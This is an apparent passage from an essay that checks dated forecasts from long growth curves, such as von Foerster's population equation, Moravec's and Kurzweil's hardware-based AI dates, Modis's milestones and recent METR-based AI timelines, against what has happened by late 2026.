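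Electric power is a useful precedent. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David described how slowly American factories adopted it. Commercial power stations opened in the early 1880s, but electric motors supplied only about 5% of factories' mechanical power in 1899 and didn't pass half until around 1919. The largest gains came after owners rebuilt their factories, replacing a central steam engine and its long drive shafts with a separate motor for each machine.

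AI could spread faster than electric motors did, because a company can start using a new model without rebuilding anything. It could also help companies reorganise. But laws, training and trust still take time to change, so machine capabilities and world output may grow at quite different rates for years.

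## How the forecasts built on long curves have fared

A curve with enough adjustable numbers can fit almost any historical data, so dated forecasts test the long curves better than a good fit to the past does. The table lists the main forecasts, including one by the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge. He wrote in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

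| Author | Year made | Curve | Event | Date | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot | 1960 | World population | Infinite population, if past growth continues | 13 November 2026 | Failed; 8.3 billion people |
| Vinge | 1993 | Computer hardware | Greater-than-human intelligence | 2005 to 2030 | Open |
| Moravec | 1998 | Computing per dollar | Cheap hardware equal to a brain | 2020s | Roughly met, by his measure of the brain |
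| Hanson | 1998 to 2000 | Growth modes | An economy that doubles in weeks | 2067 to 2120 | Open |
| Kurzweil | 1999 | Computing per dollar | A machine that passes as human | 2029 | Open, and plausible |
| Modis | 2002 | Milestones (logistic) | The next major milestone | About 2033 | He dated it to 2023 |
| Panov | 2003 | Milestones | Limit of his shrinking phases | 2004 | Passed |
| Kurzweil | 2005 | Computing per dollar | Technological singularity | 2045 | Open |
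| Schmidhuber | 2006 | Turning points in history | A radical change | By 2015 | Too vague to score |
| Schmidhuber | 2006 | Turning points in history | Convergence of history | 2030 to 2040 | Open |
| Korotayev | 2018 | Modis's and Panov's milestones | Acceleration gives way to a slowdown | 2027 to 2029 | Open |
| Roodman | 2020 | World product | Economic explosion | Median 2047 | Open, but growth is far below the curve |

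Some of the open forecasts already look weak. Roodman's hyperbola implies that the world economy will grow about 9% in 2026, roughly three times the actual rate. The slowdown that Korotayev expects would take decades to confirm because major milestones are so far apart.

Schmidhuber expected the 2015 change to come when some computers matched the brain in raw computing power. The fastest supercomputer of 2015 met that condition, performing about 3 × 10¹⁶ operations per second, 30 times what Carlsmith thinks is probably enough to match the brain. But Schmidhuber did not say what the change would be. Deep learning, which spread quickly after 2012, might qualify, or there may have been no such change.

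### Von Foerster's Friday

On Friday 13 November 2026, there were about 8.3 billion people. Statistics Times' *Demographics of World* (2026) gives the United Nations projection for the year as 8.30 billion, with growth of 0.83%. The exact day was a joke, since it was von Foerster's birthday, as the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen explains in Gibbs (2026), *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*. The date that Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, actually calculated was 2026.87, give or take 5.5 years. Their equation was:

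N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / τ^0.99

Here N is world population and τ is the number of years left until 2026.87. The table compares the formula's values for N with UN mid-year estimates.

| Year | Equation (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1990 | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 11 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 29 | 7.9 |
| 2026 | 480 | 8.3 |

The equation is wrong even allowing for its margin of error. With the latest end date that margin permits, in 2032, it gives about 31 billion people for 2026.

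For three decades, however, the equation's forecasts were too low. Ortiz-Ospina (2026), in *Global population growth peaked six decades ago*, reports that the growth rate peaked at over 2% a year in 1963, when the equation implied only 1.6%. The implied rate then rose while actual growth slowed, and it overtook the actual rate in the mid-1970s. By 2000 the equation implied 3.8%, but DataReportal's *Digital 2026* puts actual growth in the early 2000s at roughly 1.2%.

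The earlier rapid growth hid the change for almost two decades. In 1987, Umpleby published "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" in *Science*. Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that population was still ahead of schedule in 1994, halfway between the forecast and the date it predicted. A total can stay close to a curve long after the process behind it has changed, but the growth rate shows the change much earlier.

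Cohen attributes the failure to von Foerster not allowing for people choosing to have fewer children. That is slightly unfair, because the 1960 paper called for a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would cut the average family to just above two children. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, argues that such control was the paper's real subject and that von Foerster never believed in the date. But the methods the 1960 paper mentioned were legislation and heavier taxes on large families, and birth rates fell in most countries without them. As DeGeurin (2026) points out in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*, the paper correctly assumed that human ingenuity would keep most of the world fed.

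Von Foerster and his colleagues also calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted the end date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. They gave their own forecast an error of about ten years. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, fitted the data again and got 2030. The estimated end date was stable, but population left the curve anyway.

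Yakovenko also found that this hyperbola fits only from about 1700 to 2000, not over the two millennia claimed in the 1960 paper. Before 1700, population followed a slower curve. He attributes the change to the industrial revolution and fossil fuels.

Yakovenko replaced the hyperbola with a curve that peaks at 8.23 billion people in 2030. According to Statistics Times' *World population*, the UN estimate reached that level in mid-2025 and is about 69 million higher a year later. Yakovenko used World Bank figures, which are slightly lower, so his forecast is off by only a small amount so far. But the UN (2024) expects the population to peak in the mid-2080s, at around 10.3 billion.

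### How Moravec's dates moved

Moravec's forecast needs an estimate of the brain's computing power and a trend in the price of computers. *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004) describes how his estimates and predicted dates changed over three decades.

| When he made the forecast | Operations per second needed | Machine | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10¹² | A million linked chips, for a few billion dollars | Mid-1980s |
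| Late 1970s | 10¹² | A supercomputer | Late 1990s |
| Mid-1980s | 10¹³ | A $10,000 computer | 2020 or 2030 |
| Late 1990s | 10¹⁴ | A $1,000 computer | About 2030 |

Some of the delay arose because the 1974 date assumed a project on the scale of the Apollo programme, which nobody funded. The rest came from higher estimates of the computing power needed to match the brain. He first compared switching operations in brains and computers, then scaled up from the retina by number of neurons, and finally by volume. The two revisions together raised the requirement a hundredfold.

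The hardware itself arrived on time or early. In the late 1970s, he said that a supercomputer could reach 10¹² operations per second in 20 years, given the kind of effort that went into weapons laboratories. ASCI Red, a machine at one such laboratory, reached that speed in 1996. In 2017, a $699 graphics card, the GTX 1080 Ti, performed 1.1 × 10¹³ operations per second, meeting his mid-1980s target years early and at a small fraction of the price.

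Moravec's last target, for about 2030, was roughly met five years early. Nvidia's RTX 5090 graphics card, released in January 2025 at a list price of $1,999 (roughly $1,000 in late-1990s money), performs about 10¹⁴ arithmetic operations per second. The comparison is slightly generous, because shops often charged more, the card needs a computer to run in, and an arithmetic operation is not quite the same as one of the instructions he counted. Even so, it is an impressive forecast of computing prices over more than 25 years.

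It was much less successful as a forecast of intelligence. Moravec wanted to know when robots would match people, and a home computer with this card is not enough to build such a robot. Such a computer also could not have produced today's AI on its own, because training GPT-3 at 10¹⁴ operations per second would take about 95 years. Leading models came from very large numbers of chips working together, which a forecast based on the price of one computer leaves out.

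### Kurzweil's 2029 date

IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*, a critical article from 2010, describes Kurzweil's $20,000 bet with the computing pioneer Mitchell Kapor that an AI will pass as human by 2029. At the time, neuroscientists and AI researchers called his schedule highly unrealistic.

The predicted date looks much more plausible now. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had people chat for five minutes with a human and a program and then say which was which. When the program was GPT-4.5, told to play a particular character, people picked it as the human 73% of the time. The bet sets a harder test, with two-hour interviews, but it has three years left to run.

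Human-level ability is a higher standard than passing as human in conversation, and the evidence from late 2026 on whether AI meets it is mixed. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models can complete software tasks that take a person about a working week. But Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Whether Kurzweil proves right in 2029 may depend on which of these abilities count toward human level.

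Kurzweil was less accurate about how human-level AI would arrive. He expected researchers to reverse-engineer the human brain first, but today's language models learned mainly from text. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he also predicted that by 2019 a $4,000 computer would match the brain, which he put at 2 × 10¹⁶ operations per second. At the hardware price Carlsmith gave in 2020, the same sum, adjusted for inflation, bought only about 6 × 10¹³ operations per second, which is some 300 times less, or about eight doublings. His forecast of human-level AI could therefore still prove right, even though he derived it from a hardware forecast that was wrong.

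### Scoring Kurzweil's other predictions

The same book contained many predictions for 2009. IEEE Spectrum reproduces Kurzweil's own assessment of them:

| His verdict | Predictions |
|---|---|
| Entirely correct by the end of 2009 | 89 |
| Essentially correct (true within a few years) | 13 |
| Partially correct | 3 |
| About ten years off | 2 |
| Wrong | 1 |

The top two groups make up 94% of the 108. Independent scores are much lower. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford University, split the predictions for 2009 into 172 statements, and volunteers judged roughly half of them correct. In *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019* (2020), he reported that other volunteers judged more than half of the book's 105 predictions for 2019 to be false.

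Much of the gap comes from how generously one reads the wording. Kurzweil predicted that eyeglass displays would project images into people's eyes. He counted this as correct because some of these products existed, and argued that he had never said they would be common. He also counted as correct a prediction that people would commonly use translation software on phone calls, citing smartphone apps that appeared at the end of 2009.

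The score also depends on how one divides the predictions. He wrote that personal computers would come in many sizes and shapes and would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewellery. Only the first half was true in 2009. A scorer can count that as one mostly correct prediction, or as one hit and one miss.

Half of the predictions were right after ten years, which is a respectable record for such specific claims, and several others came true later. But Kurzweil claims to know the timing of change, so a prediction that comes true ten years late counts against his law even if it was a good guess about technology.

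### A forecast that Modis could hardly miss

In 2002, Modis forecast a major milestone around 2033 using a logistic curve, while an exponential curve gave 2009. He did not say what the milestone would be. He later chose AI and dated it to 2023, which made the logistic forecast slightly closer than the exponential one.

Choosing a different date could have reversed the result. If AI dates from AlexNet's victory in 2012, it came three years after the exponential forecast and 21 years before the logistic one. If it dates from the first machines that match people at nearly everything, and those arrive in 2031, the logistic forecast will have been off by only two years. All three dates are defensible, and Modis's method provides no way to choose among them.

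Modis's new forecast, for a milestone around 2052, has the same weakness. Suppose AI systems take over most scientific research in 2028. That could count as a new milestone, 24 years too early, or as part of the AI milestone of 2023. His milestones often combine several events, so the second choice would be normal. To make the forecast falsifiable, he would need to state in advance what qualifies as a milestone, how to date it, and how far off the date can be before he abandons the curve.

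### Forecasts over months instead of decades

Short-run forecasts of AI progress are easier to test because they concern a defined quantity and can be checked soon. In January 2026, when the best model had a METR time horizon of about five hours, Ajeya Cotra predicted the longest horizon at the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. She describes the forecast in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

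By early March, she already considered this much too conservative. Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after the previous leader, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, though the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. A best horizon of about one working week, or 40 hours, in late 2026 would be near the top of her range.

In METR's January 2026 update, the time horizon doubled every 196.5 days over the whole record, but every 130.8 days since 2023. Starting from five hours, a year of growth would bring it to 18 hours at the slower pace and 35 hours at the faster one. The trend since 2023 gave the better forecast. Faisal reports that the doubling time has since fallen to about 3.6 months, or 110 days.

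The horizon estimates are less exact than they look. ErnestScribbler found that allowing for people's failed attempts at the tasks would raise the horizons by 28 to 47%. That equals one to two months of progress at the current pace, which matters little for a forecast in years. More seriously, Fithian showed that multiplying task length by a given factor does not add a fixed amount of difficulty. METR, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues state in the full title of their 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

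The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, has used METR's horizons to predict when AI will automate its own development. Its best-known work is *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025). The title refers to the year they considered most likely, although their median dates were somewhat later.

The AI 2027 scenario gave numbers that others could check. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), by Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, concluded that measured progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. In July they raised this to about 75%. This is also a self-assessment, but unlike Kurzweil's, it found a clear error and gave its size. The result again depended on how the predictions were averaged. Grouping them by category gave 58 to 66%, while averaging them individually gave 75%.

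The group's forecast dates have moved quickly. The table covers two milestones. An "automated coder" is an AI that a leading AI company would value more than all its human software engineers. A "superhuman AI researcher" is one that the company would value more than a team of the best human researchers working without AI.

| Published | Forecast | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder moves from late 2029 to mid-2028 | Faster growth in METR's time horizons |
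| August 2026 | Slightly earlier dates | New methods based on engineers' productivity and on revenue |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher likely in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown | METR's estimate of faster progress at Anthropic |

In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, still considered the time horizon the best single piece of evidence. By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, preferred to look at how much AI speeds up software engineers. They explained that nobody knows what time horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. People also disagree about whether the horizon's doubling time should keep shrinking, and the answer can change the forecast date a great deal.

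The November forecast depends heavily on METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, with AI responsible for perhaps 80% of the increase. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated from this that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put actual progress five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Before this, even Kokotajlo, who expected the earliest dates, had given only a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

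If Tadepalli is right that AI caused less than half of the increase, the factor is at most about 1.5. METR's range for the total speed-up, 1.3 to 3, makes the factor even more uncertain. The forecast could therefore move back as quickly as it moved forward. But it is one of the easiest forecasts in this field to refute, since 2027 is about to begin.

### What a correct date would support

If human-level AI arrives in 2029, Kurzweil will have predicted the date thirty years in advance, but that will do little to confirm a curve that begins with the first cells.

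His date and Moravec's come from the same kind of calculation, which uses the computing power of a brain, the computing power that a given sum of money buys today, and the time that power takes to double. If computers have to become 100,000 times as powerful, they need about 16.6 doublings, which take about 17 years at one a year or 33 years at one every two years. The calculation doesn't use the growth of genomes and brains over hundreds of millions of years, so someone who believed that evolution has no direction would get the same date from the same figures.

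The milestone curves use the whole record, but their end dates depend almost entirely on the last few entries. A breakthrough in 2029 would therefore be weak evidence that the trend held over the billions of years before those entries.

It would also fit curves that disagree with each other. It would fall on Kurzweil's date for human-level AI, within Vinge's range and on Korotayev's end date for Modis's milestones, yet Kurzweil expects change to keep accelerating after that date, while Korotayev expects it to slow down. There are so many forecasts for the years between 2027 and 2047 that any major advance in that period is likely to match at least one.

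Von Foerster's equation was a fairer test of forecasting from a long curve, because it used two thousand years of data and predicted a specific world population for every later year. Its predictions failed when people's behaviour changed, and Yakovenko's analysis suggests that the equation had never fit most of those two thousand years.

A long curve would gain real support if data from before computers yielded a forecast that the trend in computing alone does not. The pace of change in the 2030s could provide such a test, because Korotayev predicts a slowdown and Kurzweil predicts continued acceleration. Both predictions cover more than the date of a single invention.
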